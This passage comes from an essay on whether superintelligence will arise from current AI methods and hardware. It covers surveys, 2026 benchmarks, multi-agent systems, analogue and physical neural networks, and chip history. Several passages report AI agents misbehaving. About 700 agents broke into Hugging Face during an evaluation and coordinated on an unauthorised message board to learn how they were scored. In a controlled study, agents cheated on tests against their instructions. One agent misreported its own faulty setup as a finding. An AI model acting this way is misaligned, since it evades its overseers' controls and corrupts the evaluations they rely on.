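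Many researchers shared the doubts about present methods in early 2025. A panel report from AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, included a survey of 475 respondents. According to Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, the survey asked whether "scaling up" current AI approaches could lead to AGI, meaning general-purpose AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. Of those who answered, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The researcher van der Weij's summary puts the sample at 67% academic and 19% corporate, and The Decoder adds that 53% of participants were from North America. The Decoder also lists weaknesses the researchers identified, including poor long-term planning, an inability to learn continuously, and no equivalent of a person's memory of past events.

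The question behind the 76% asked only about scaling up current approaches, and it covered all of them, although people often cite the result as a verdict on language models. Someone who expected today's methods to succeed after a few more years of ordinary improvements could have answered "unlikely". Prosaic AGI allows for such improvements as long as none of them is a fundamentally new idea, so the survey didn't measure how many researchers had ruled it out. The sample also matters, because academics can rarely train the largest models and don't see unpublished results from inside companies, though most also have less of a financial stake in the answer.

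### Proofs and benchmarks since September 2026

The respondents were judging the systems of early 2025, and AI systems have changed a great deal since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched that tier in July 2025. Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that "Greg", evidently OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had declared that AGI was here.

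The methods behind these scores look largely familiar. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of research on pretraining (the initial training on a vast body of data), reinforcement learning and alignment, all of which developers were using in 2025. Latent Space calls the model "lightly looped", which presumably means signals pass through some of its layers more than once. This new way of wiring a network is hardly a new idea about intelligence, so Astra is good evidence for the prosaic view.

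The software company MindStudio points out, however, that Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, and that OpenAI compared this with scores older models had earned under less favourable conditions. Preserving the reasoning is fair if the finished product does the same, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement. MindStudio also reports that the benchmark's team doesn't regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence, though it does see a step change in interactive reasoning.

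Mathematics offers stronger evidence, because a proof of an open problem can't be in the training data. An OpenAI system has produced a proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics that physicists use to describe the forces between subatomic particles. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the written version is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI had not released it by 12 November, but that physicists appointed by the company had affirmed the computer-checked version. A proof checker can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question physicists mean to ask. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

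These proofs count against LeCun's argument about errors. At roughly 500 tokens a page, 1,147 pages come to about 570,000 tokens. If mistakes could not be corrected, a model would need to make fewer than one fatal mistake in about 800,000 tokens to have an even chance of finishing such a proof correctly. The system far more likely made many mistakes and then removed them. A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before it, so a system can keep trying until a step passes and then build on it safely. Digital gates keep errors from building up in a similar way.

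Researchers who relied on the formula underestimated what current methods could do with reliable error checking. The formula may still be a fair guide to long tasks without such checking.

### Tasks without an answer key

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think the difference between these kinds of task is becoming more important. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verifiable results and how well it does on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they are not predicting that progress will stall. But when they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. (An agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a file system or a web browser, and work through many steps without a person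 directing each one.)

Epoch AI tested for the same kind of weakness by trying to automate its own staff's work. Its researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They graded the results by the standard they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Every one of those results would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it.

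In general the models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a pattern from examples or exercising judgement. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 was given plenty of examples of Epoch's style and asked for a graphic to match, but it produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

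Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they couldn't simply have been left to mark and improve their own drafts.

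"None met the standard" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. In October it removed one that involved making a basic chart, since Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing the easy tasks, the test will keep showing failures as long as any hard ones remain. The rise from 65% for the best model in October to 82% in November is also large, if the two rounds are comparable.

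Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported a much lower figure in another November test, *GDPx*. The best model scored 12% on this benchmark of valuable professional work in eleven fields, including law, chip design, biology and trading. The researchers wanted a test that would be hard for the strongest models, so the score reflects their choice of tasks as well as the models' ability. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an evaluation from the non-profit METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

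With present methods, AI already outperforms most mathematicians on problems that a computer can check. It is still unclear whether these methods can achieve the same in research planning, management or design. The gap need not be permanent. Training improves whatever developers can score, so one would expect ability to grow first where scoring is easy. Developers may find better ways to score other work, or skills learned on checkable problems may carry over to it. If AI still lags at open-ended work after several more generations of models, LeCun and Byrnes will have a much stronger case.

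Superintelligence requires both kinds of ability, so a new method could still be necessary. A new substrate would less obviously fix the faults that Epoch found. An agent that mistakes the result of its own faulty setup for a discovery has made an error of judgement, and it isn't clear why a faster or more unusual chip would prevent that.

### From waking networks to patchwork AGI

The software could also surprise its makers without a new learning method. Vinge's networks that "wake up" are an early example. Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, included something similar in a 2012 paper on whether intelligence can explode. The paths he listed were human minds copied into computers and then improved, software that reasons from stored knowledge, agents that learn from experience, programs that evolve, and the awakening of the internet. Only the last might happen without anyone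 intending it.

Neither of them explained much about how this would happen. Connecting more computers lets them exchange more messages, but that doesn't explain why the whole should become intelligent. In December 2025, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered a more concrete version, which they called "patchwork AGI". They suggested that general ability might first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills but aren't general individually. One might be good at finding information, another at writing code and another at checking figures, and they could pass work to each other much as firms do. Since most safety research deals with single systems, such a group might become generally capable before anyone thought to test it as a whole.

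Large groups also have a simpler advantage. Suppose one agent has a probability p of solving a problem, N agents try it independently, and something can recognise a correct answer:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each agent has a 0.1% chance of success, 5,000 independent agents have a 99.3% chance that at least one succeeds. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. The gain also disappears if nobody can tell which of the 5,000 answers is right, as is usual with open-ended work. Many separate attempts can produce an impressive result without any organisation among the agents, so anyone looking for a collective mind has to rule out this explanation first.

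### Agents that organised themselves

Agents organised themselves without permission in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. Roughly 1,200 agents communicated on the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

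InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents pursued goals none of them could have achieved alone. This is better evidence of unplanned organisation than Vinge or Hutter had. An engineer who tested the agents one at a time could have missed both the cooperation and what it made possible.

The incident isn't evidence of a superintelligence, though. The comparison is between a group of agents and one agent, whereas superintelligence is judged by comparison with people, and groups of human hackers also break into companies. The incident shows what the agents could do in only one field, computer security, where they were already strong. The group also had a modest aim, which seems to have been mainly to find out how its test worked.

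An incident can't show what caused the agents to influence each other, because nobody can rerun it with one thing changed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that did this under controlled conditions, with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent that passed the faulty test anyway had almost certainly cheated.

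Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Cheating rose to 30 of 68 among lone agents that received this sentence and fell to 4 of 68 among agents in teams that didn't.

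Seeing a successful cheat had a much stronger effect. Of the agents who could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though an AI reviewer had approved only 1 of the 172 cheats. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

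Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

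The weights stayed the same throughout, so these differences came from what each agent could read. Even with known technology, a developer could understand every chip, have excellent data on how a model behaves alone, and still be badly wrong about how a thousand copies will behave together. Vaid suggests that evaluators let models see other agents' graded work before deciding that the models are safe.

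But the bad habit that spread through the networks was one that any agent could have picked up on its own, and some did. Copying it made agents worse at following instructions and no better at programming. The networks didn't settle into a lasting new state either, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so it's uncertain how often this would happen in ordinary use or with other kinds of work.

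To show that a collective of agents had become more than the sum of its members, researchers would have to compare it with its best member, giving both the same total amount of computing, on tasks where repeated guessing doesn't help. Even a clear win would not show that the collective was a superintelligence, because companies already do things that none of their employees could do alone, such as designing airliners. To count as a superintelligence, the collective would have to be far better than such organisations in nearly every field.

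## Hardware that learns from its own physics

A group of AI agents can surprise its makers while running on chips that engineers understand very well, but the hardware could also be something nobody fully understands. Thompson's tone circuit, which relied on unintended effects in one patch of silicon, is a small example. Some researchers want to build whole neural networks in a similar way, using analogue (non-digital) hardware and letting each device learn to exploit its own peculiarities. Among the substrates people have described, this is the clearest case of one whose makers might not know exactly how it works.

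### Mortal computation

An analogue circuit can do a neuron's multiplying and adding with two basic laws of electricity. The current through a component equals the voltage across it times its conductance (how easily it lets current through), and currents that meet at a junction add together. If voltages represent the inputs and conductances represent the weights, two components joined to one wire give:

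(0.2 volts × 3 microsiemens) + (0.1 volts × 5 microsiemens) = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 microamps

An analogue circuit can multiply two numbers by representing one as a voltage and the other as a conductance, so that the resulting current is their product. A digital chip needs about 64 single-bit operations to multiply two 8-bit numbers, and has to power transistors for each one. In his 2022 paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton considered the analogue method a lot more sensible.

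Its weakness is that no two components are exactly alike. One that should have a conductance of 5 microsiemens might have 4.6, and the total would then be 1.06. In a network with many layers, these errors could build up, like the ones that blurred the photograph in the MIT course text. Digital designers use energy and careful manufacturing to hide such differences. Hinton suggested leaving them in and having a learning procedure find weights that suit each chip. Chips meant for the same job could then vary widely in ways nobody had measured. If one component conducted too little, training would turn it up or compensate elsewhere.

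The resulting weights would be useful only on the chip that learned them. Hinton called this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. In return he expected huge savings in energy and manufacturing cost, and he thought it might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

A chip could still pass on some of what it had learned through distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the outputs of an old one. Suppose the old chip gives a handwritten 7 a 90% chance of being a 7, a 9% chance of being a 1 and almost no chance of being an 8. The new chip trains to reproduce these percentages, so it also learns that this 7 looks a little like a 1. It ends up behaving roughly like the old chip, but with different weights.

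### Why backpropagation needs a model

Mortal computation requires a way to train hardware whose details are unknown, and backpropagation, the standard method, isn't designed for that. In a network with many layers, an early weight affects the error only through the steps after it. Backpropagation finds the gradient for each weight by working backwards from the error and multiplying together the slopes of the steps in between. A step's slope is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly.

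Take a chain in which an unfamiliar component f sits between two weights:

prediction = w₂ × f(w₁x)

gradient for w₁ = 2 × (prediction − target) × w₂ × (slope of f) × x

An engineer can measure the prediction but must get the slope of f from a model of the component. Suppose x, w₂ and the prediction are all 1, and the target is 3. The gradient is then −4 times the slope. If the slope is 2, the gradient is −8, and training should raise w₁. An engineer who thinks the slope is 1.5 gets −6, which is inaccurate but still moves w₁ in the right direction. But if the component is overloaded, so that its output falls as its input rises, the true slope might be −0.5. The true gradient would then be +2, and the engineer's adjustment would increase the error.

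Hinton wrote that backpropagation requires "perfect knowledge" of the forward computation, which is true if the gradient has to be exact. But the example suggests that training can tolerate a model that gets the size of a slope wrong, as long as it usually gets the direction right.

Engineers can also train without a model by changing a weight slightly and checking whether the result improves. With a million weights, testing them one at a time takes a million extra runs per training step. Changing them all at once takes only one extra run but makes it hard to tell which changes helped. Hinton pointed out that the adjustments have to shrink as the number of weights grows, so that the noise averages out, and concluded that this approach can't compete with backpropagation in networks with millions or billions of weights.

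### Two forward passes

Hinton's alternative, the forward-forward algorithm, gives every layer its own goal, so no error has to travel backwards. Each layer tries to produce strong outputs for real data and weak outputs for fake data. Hinton measured the strength of a layer's response by its goodness, the sum of the squares of its neurons' outputs:

goodness = y₁² + y₂² + … + yₙ²

A formula turns this into the layer's estimate of the probability that the data is real, where θ is a fixed threshold:

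p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(goodness − θ))

The positive pass runs real data through the network and adjusts the weights to raise the goodness of each layer. The negative pass runs fake data through in the same direction and adjusts the weights to lower it. To teach a network to recognise digits, Hinton wrote a label into the edge of each picture. A picture of a 7 counted as real if it was labelled "7" and as fake if it was labelled "2". Because the real and fake pictures differed only in their labels, the network had to learn which label goes with which shape.

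Suppose a layer has two neurons and a threshold of 2. Its outputs are 1.5 and 1.0 for the correctly labelled 7, and 1.2 and 0.8 for the mislabelled one. Hinton's rule changes each weight in proportion to its input, the neuron's output and how wrong p is. If the input vector has length 1 and the step size is 0.1, the rule multiplies every output by 1 + 0.2(1 − p) in the positive pass and by 1 − 0.2p in the negative pass. The table treats the passes separately, although in practice they change the same weights and partly undo each other's changes.

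| | Goodness before | p before | Outputs change by | Goodness after | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive pass | 3.25 | 0.78 | +4.5% | 3.55 | 0.82 |
| Negative pass | 2.08 | 0.52 | −10.4% | 1.67 | 0.42 |

The mislabelled picture gets the larger correction because the layer had slightly favoured the wrong answer. The network rescales the layer's outputs to a standard overall length before passing them to the next layer. Otherwise the next layer could separate real from fake from signal strength alone, and would learn nothing new.

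A layer needs only its own inputs and outputs to make these adjustments, so an unknown component between two layers doesn't stop either of them from learning. Hinton noted that the component could even behave randomly. But the rule assumes that turning up a weight in a neuron it trains raises that neuron's output in proportion to the input. It would probably still work if the neuron responded unevenly, but not if the output often fell when it should have risen. The method therefore requires some knowledge of the hardware, though much less than backpropagation does.

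The original tests were small. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a forward-forward network with four layers of 2,000 neurons got 1.36% of the test images wrong after 60 passes through the training data. Comparable networks trained by backpropagation typically reach about 1.4% after 20 passes. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, backpropagation got 37% wrong with two layers and 39% with three, while the best forward-forward result was 41% in both cases. Hinton also used 248 short strings from Aesop's fables to show that a network could make its own fake data by predicting the next letter.

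These results show that the method learns, but the networks had only a few million connections. They were also digital simulations, so Hinton hadn't tested the method's main selling point on an analogue chip. He said the method was unlikely to replace backpropagation where power isn't an issue. *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (Guo, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced another method that uses only forward passes, but its optical test case was also a simulation.

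### Why Hinton came to favour digital machines

A year after proposing mortal computation, Hinton was arguing that digital machines would probably win. The abstract of his November 2023 talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, still says that analogue hardware uses very little power, but it lists two advantages digital computers have in learning. They can use backpropagation, which scales much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware, and their copies can share what they learn.

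Copies of a digital network can share what they learn because each weight has the same effect in every copy. Suppose three copies read different documents, and their training would change one weight by +0.05, −0.01 and +0.02. If every copy instead changes that weight by the average, +0.02, each gains something from all three documents. A network with a billion weights can exchange a billion such numbers at once. On mortal hardware, the same setting has a different effect on each device, so averaging the settings would be of little use. Distillation is much slower than sharing weight changes, because the new chip gets only ten probabilities to learn from for each picture of a digit.

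Hinton concluded that large digital systems probably learn far better than brains do and may soon greatly surpass people in intelligence. This supports the expectation that the first superintelligence will run on established hardware, and it is somewhat more credible because Hinton himself made the case for the alternative. But his argument is about the fastest way to learn, and a company could still train a network on digital chips and then move it to analogue ones to save electricity, provided those chips were similar enough to accept the weights. These chips wouldn't be mortal in Hinton's sense, because their weights would have been copied from other hardware and could be copied again.

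### How researchers train physical networks

*Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term physical neural network for a system that is at least partly analogue and has adjustable weights. Some of these systems copy a digital network operation by operation, like the circuit that multiplies voltages by conductances. Others take whatever a material naturally does to a signal and train it to be useful. The second approach can save more energy, but engineers often don't know what a material needs to perform a given computation.

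The most cautious way to train either kind is to train a digital twin, a simulation of the device, by backpropagation and copy the settings to the real hardware. Momeni and colleagues note that the twin tends to leave out details including noise, misaligned parts and flaws in the material. Greater accuracy requires more computing, because halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid gives eight times as many points to calculate. Training the twin also usually takes more computing than training an ordinary digital network, so any savings have to come later, when the device is in use.

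Physics-aware training can use a less accurate twin. The real device processes the data, and the twin supplies only the slopes for the backward calculation. The measured error then includes the effects of the device's noise and flaws, so training can correct for them. The twin's gradient has to point in roughly the right direction, as in the example where an engineer used a slope of 1.5 instead of 2. Researchers have trained optical, mechanical and electronic systems this way. One optical network had 10,000 adjustable parameters, which is a lot for a physical device but far fewer than the billions of weights in a language model.

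Reservoir computing requires even less understanding. Engineers leave the device as it is, feed in signals, record how it responds and train only a final layer that combines the recordings. They can often train this layer by solving one set of equations instead of making thousands of small adjustments. Almost any material will work if its response is complex enough and not simply proportional to the input. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of the field, compares the reservoir to a mathematical transformation that makes a complicated problem simple enough for the final layer to solve. The drawback is that the device itself never learns, so if its responses don't contain what the task requires, the final layer can't supply it.

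Other researchers try to train the inner layers without a model of the whole device. One method, direct feedback alignment, multiplies the final error by fixed random numbers and sends the result straight to every layer. During training, the network's weights shift until these random signals become useful. Hinton thought random feedback worked surprisingly well on small tasks but scaled badly, though he was discussing an older version that passes the signals back layer by layer. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024) reports that the direct version does scale to modern networks. The paper uses an optical device for the random multiplication, but says optical computing was still limited to "relatively small toy tasks."

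A University of Tokyo system from November 2026, built around a loop of optical fibre, appears to use a version of this method called SS-DFA. In fibre-loop computers, pulses of light follow one another round a coil, and the strength of each pulse can represent the output of one neuron. The same few components handle every pulse, so a small machine can simulate many neurons, though more slowly. Physicists understand extremely well how light travels through glass fibre, but the training still has to cope with the noise and losses in one particular loop.

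Two results from 2026 come closer to real mortal computation. *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck* (2026) gives each physical unit its own training goal, much as Hinton gave one to each layer. The researchers used this method to train networks on an optical platform and on one made of memristors, components that keep whatever conductance they were last set to. They chose these platforms to represent physical systems with "known and unknown properties," so they were testing whether the method could work without a complete description of the hardware. *Turning a Flaw into Feature* (Maier, 2026) describes a chip from Cai, Tao and colleagues that uses drift, the slow change in a stored conductance that engineers normally try to prevent. The chip models the folded surface of the human brain, which requires repeatedly choosing how large a step to take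 through a calculation. Digital hardware spends much of its time choosing step sizes, and the team wanted the drifting memory to do this instead.

Some devices would remain unpredictable even with better measurement. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) studies hardware in which each neuron randomly fires or doesn't. If a neuron has a 70% chance of firing, an engineer who runs it 100 times will typically misjudge that chance by about five percentage points. Nobody can predict the result of a single run, though engineers may understand the physics well and can take the odds into account in training.

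Robotics is one area where small devices may be useful without matching a data centre. *Physical neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control* (Vidamour, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) addresses systems that must constantly adjust their actions. *Robotics meets physics* (Indaco, 2026) reports that Oxford physicists have controlled a robot with hardware that computes using physical waves.

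Momeni and colleagues ask whether physical networks could allow AI models 1,000 times larger than those of 2024, and answer "yes, with enough research." Many of them build such devices, so they know the field well and have an interest in its success. They acknowledge that when they wrote, no training method for physical networks had matched backpropagation in scale and performance. Guo and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that most physical networks still depend on digital computers for training.

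### Un-0, a simulation of a machine nobody had built

The most ambitious recent result comes from a start-up, Unconventional AI, which released an image generator called Un-0 in June 2026. Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) explains it by analogy with metronomes. Two metronomes on the same table affect each other through the surface and may fall into step or settle into opposite swings. Un-0 does something similar with a large population of oscillators, each described by its phase, the point it has reached in its cycle. The speed at which each phase changes is:

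speed of θᵢ = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural speed and Kᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j pulls on it. Two oscillators are enough to show what the couplings do. If both pull on each other with strength K, the gap between their phases stops changing when:

sin(gap) = difference in natural speeds ÷ 2K

With a speed difference of 1 and K = 1, the sine of the phase difference is 0.5, so the two oscillators settle 30° apart. With K = 0.4, the sine would have to be 1.25, which is impossible, so they never lock together. A negative K pushes them towards opposite phases. Training Un-0 means finding the natural speeds and couplings that turn a random start into a useful pattern. A network of 1,000 oscillators would have about a million couplings to set.

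To make a picture of a volcano, for example, the program starts the oscillators at random phases, and a smaller group that represents the category pushes on them for a fixed time. A decoder then turns the resulting phases into pixels. The model's download page, Unconventional AI's *Un-0*, offers two separately trained versions, one for pictures 32 pixels square and one for 64.

The larger version has a Fréchet inception distance of 6.74 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. This score compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The company says Un-0 performs as well as leading conventional methods did when they were first published, but still needs to do better for its number of parameters. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model* overstates the results by calling them comparable to state-of-the-art systems like Stable Diffusion.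 The original Stable Diffusion, from 2022, made pictures 512 pixels square, with 64 times as many pixels as Un-0's largest, and could follow a written description instead of just a category.

All of this ran on ordinary computers. The Next Web reported in June that the company had not built a physical chip and had given no timeline for commercial hardware. A simulation can show that coupled oscillators can make pictures, but it can't measure the energy that real oscillators would use. The experiment therefore can't support the company's statement that Un-0 "validates" the greater efficiency of physical substrates.

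Its target is a thousandfold energy saving, which Krishnamoorthy hopes to reach in five years, according to a set of company slides, *The next substrate for intelligence*. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that conventional digital silicon could become at most about 200 times better than an H100, give or take a factor of five, so the target is near the top of what ordinary chips might achieve. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* attributes the expected saving to current flowing freely round closed loops, without transistors rapidly switching. But The Next Web describes the design as using ring oscillators, which normally consist of an odd number of inverting gates joined in a circle. Their transistors use energy each time they switch, which they do in every cycle. The saving would have to come from doing much more useful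 computation in each cycle, and the energy used by the decoder counts too.

Oscillator chips exist for other tasks. *Nature Electronics* published a 1,968-oscillator circuit for optimisation problems in 2022, which *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (2026) cites. A chip for generating images would also have to switch quickly between categories. *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) notes that if an auxiliary group needs different couplings for each category, the hardware must be reprogrammed every time the category changes. It proposes keeping one set of couplings and giving each oscillator a small extra push that depends on the category.

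In October, Unconventional AI said it was buying the Israeli chip start-up NeuReality. Unconventional AI had raised $475 million the previous December, according to The Algemeiner's *Unconventional AI Buys Israeli Chip Startup NeuReality to Speed Product Development* (2026). The funding and the purchase show that investors take the idea seriously, but are not evidence that the chip will work.

### Physics, device or learned behaviour

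Someone who says that nobody understands a machine like this could mean that the physics is unknown, that nobody has measured the individual device, or that nobody can explain what it has learned.

| System | Physics | Individual device | What it has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue chip trained by forward-forward | Known | Largely unmeasured, by design | Mostly unexplained |
| Network with physics-aware training | Known well enough for a rough model | Partly modelled | Mostly unexplained |
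| Reservoir | May be unknown | May be unmeasured | Confined to one simple layer |
| Optical fibre loop | Known | Noise and losses vary | Mostly unexplained |
| Un-0 in simulation | An exact equation | No device exists | Mostly unexplained |

The physics of this hardware is usually well understood. Un-0's equation is the Kuramoto model, which dates from the 1970s. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) lists other things researchers study with equations of this kind, including power grids, superconducting circuits and fireflies that flash in unison. If the oscillators in every pair pull on each other equally and all have the same natural speed, physicists can prove that the system will settle, like a ball rolling downhill. Even then, engineers don't know from the couplings which picture it will settle on.

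Mortal computation adds ignorance about the individual device, which is partly a choice. An engineer could measure every component on a small analogue chip, but measuring a large one would be slow, and the measurements would go out of date as the components drifted. Ordinary silicon has the same underlying messiness; *Conventional Silicon as an Unconventional Computing Substrate* (2026) calls it noisy and "not physically neutral". Digital designers prevent these effects from changing the answer, whereas mortal computation would let the answer depend on them.

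Learned behaviour is hard to explain on any hardware, including standard accelerators. On a mortal chip, though, engineers would have to explain the weights and the device together, and an explanation that worked for one chip might not apply to another.

None of these machines counts as unimagined hardware, because engineers choose the material, know broadly which effects it will use, and decide what to train it for. If superintelligence ran on mortal chips, the known-technology claim would be false, because nobody could explain how the hardware works in the way engineers can now explain digital chips. But Hinton and others would still have described the substrate years in advance.

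The results so far also suggest that the less people know about the hardware, the less they can train it to do. Un-0 handles a larger task than Hinton's digits or tiny photographs, and its simulated oscillators follow their equation exactly, so its developers had all the information backpropagation needs. On a real chip, oscillators would run slightly fast or slow and couplings would miss their intended values. The company would have to make the chips almost identical, which takes money and energy, or train each one separately and give up much of the advantage of copying.

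## How soon a new substrate could matter

Unconventional AI released Un-0 in June without a chip to run it on. Even a company with a working device still has to make it reliable, manufacture it cheaply and persuade programmers to use it, which can take decades. Meanwhile, some AI developers expect AI to match human abilities within a few years, and they are filling data centres with silicon chips. A new substrate can matter to the first superintelligence only if it reaches a large scale before silicon systems become superintelligent.

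### Printing chips with extreme ultraviolet

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals, repeating this dozens of times to build up a chip. Shorter wavelengths print finer details. In the mid-1980s the industry used light of 436 and 365 nanometres. A few researchers began experimenting with much shorter wavelengths and eventually settled on 13.5 nanometres, in the extreme ultraviolet (EUV).

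Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, saw that a new kind of mirror could focus such light. In 1986 he reported the first images to a highly sceptical audience (SPIE, *Hiroo Kinoshita*). That year Bell Labs proposed a similar approach to the American government. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, quotes an "extremely negative" review of the proposal. The reviewer insisted that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 microns, but chips passed that size within twenty years.

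In the mid-1990s, industry planners forecast that factories would need a new printing method by 2005. In 1997 a task force ranked EUV fourth, behind methods that used X-rays, electrons or ions. The Dutch company ASML began its EUV programme the same year, shipped prototypes in 2006, and delivered a pre-production machine in 2010 and a production model in 2013. The first phones with EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019, 33 years after Kinoshita's talk. *Making EUV* (Hofman 2022), ASML's own history, quotes Jos Benschop, who started the programme and had once predicted volume production in 2006, admitting that it was "13 years late."

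Part of the delay came from physics. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off nearly perfect mirrors. The machine produces the light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, which turns the tin into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. Factories needed 250 watts of this light to print 125 wafers an hour, and for years ASML's suppliers fell far short. Chipmakers also needed time to adapt their masks, chemicals and design software after the machines arrived.

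Engineers also found ways to print finer patterns with the older, longer wavelengths by using more steps, so chips kept improving without EUV. According to VerWey, this made the research less urgent. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 printing steps with the older method and nine with EUV. The older method was slow and expensive, but it kept the industry going through most of the delay.

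EUV prints smaller transistors on the same substrate, silicon, for customers who already knew what they wanted to do with them. Intel put $200 million into the technology in 1992 and another $250 million, with partners, in 1997. In 2012 ASML's three biggest customers committed $6 billion more. A new computing material could need a comparable manufacturing effort, and then new circuit designs and software.

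### How GPUs changed jobs

GPUs moved into AI much faster because factories were already making them. Their makers designed them to draw pictures for video games, a task that repeats the same simple arithmetic on millions of points. During the 2000s researchers noticed that neural networks need much the same arithmetic. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

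A network trained on GPUs won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and most of the field switched to GPUs within a few years. The move took about a decade from the first experiments. Gamers had already paid for the chip designs and production lines, so AI researchers could buy the chips in a shop.

Designing a new chip for an established factory is quicker still. Hooker puts the usual cost at $30–80 million and the time at two to three years. Google took about 15 months to design its first TPU and deploy it in its data centres. All these chips use silicon transistors, though, and a device that needs its own materials and machines takes much longer. A builder who wants something new within five years would do best to look for a device that existing chip factories can make.

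### The hardware lottery

Software that suits the old hardware also delays the adoption of a new substrate. Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best one.

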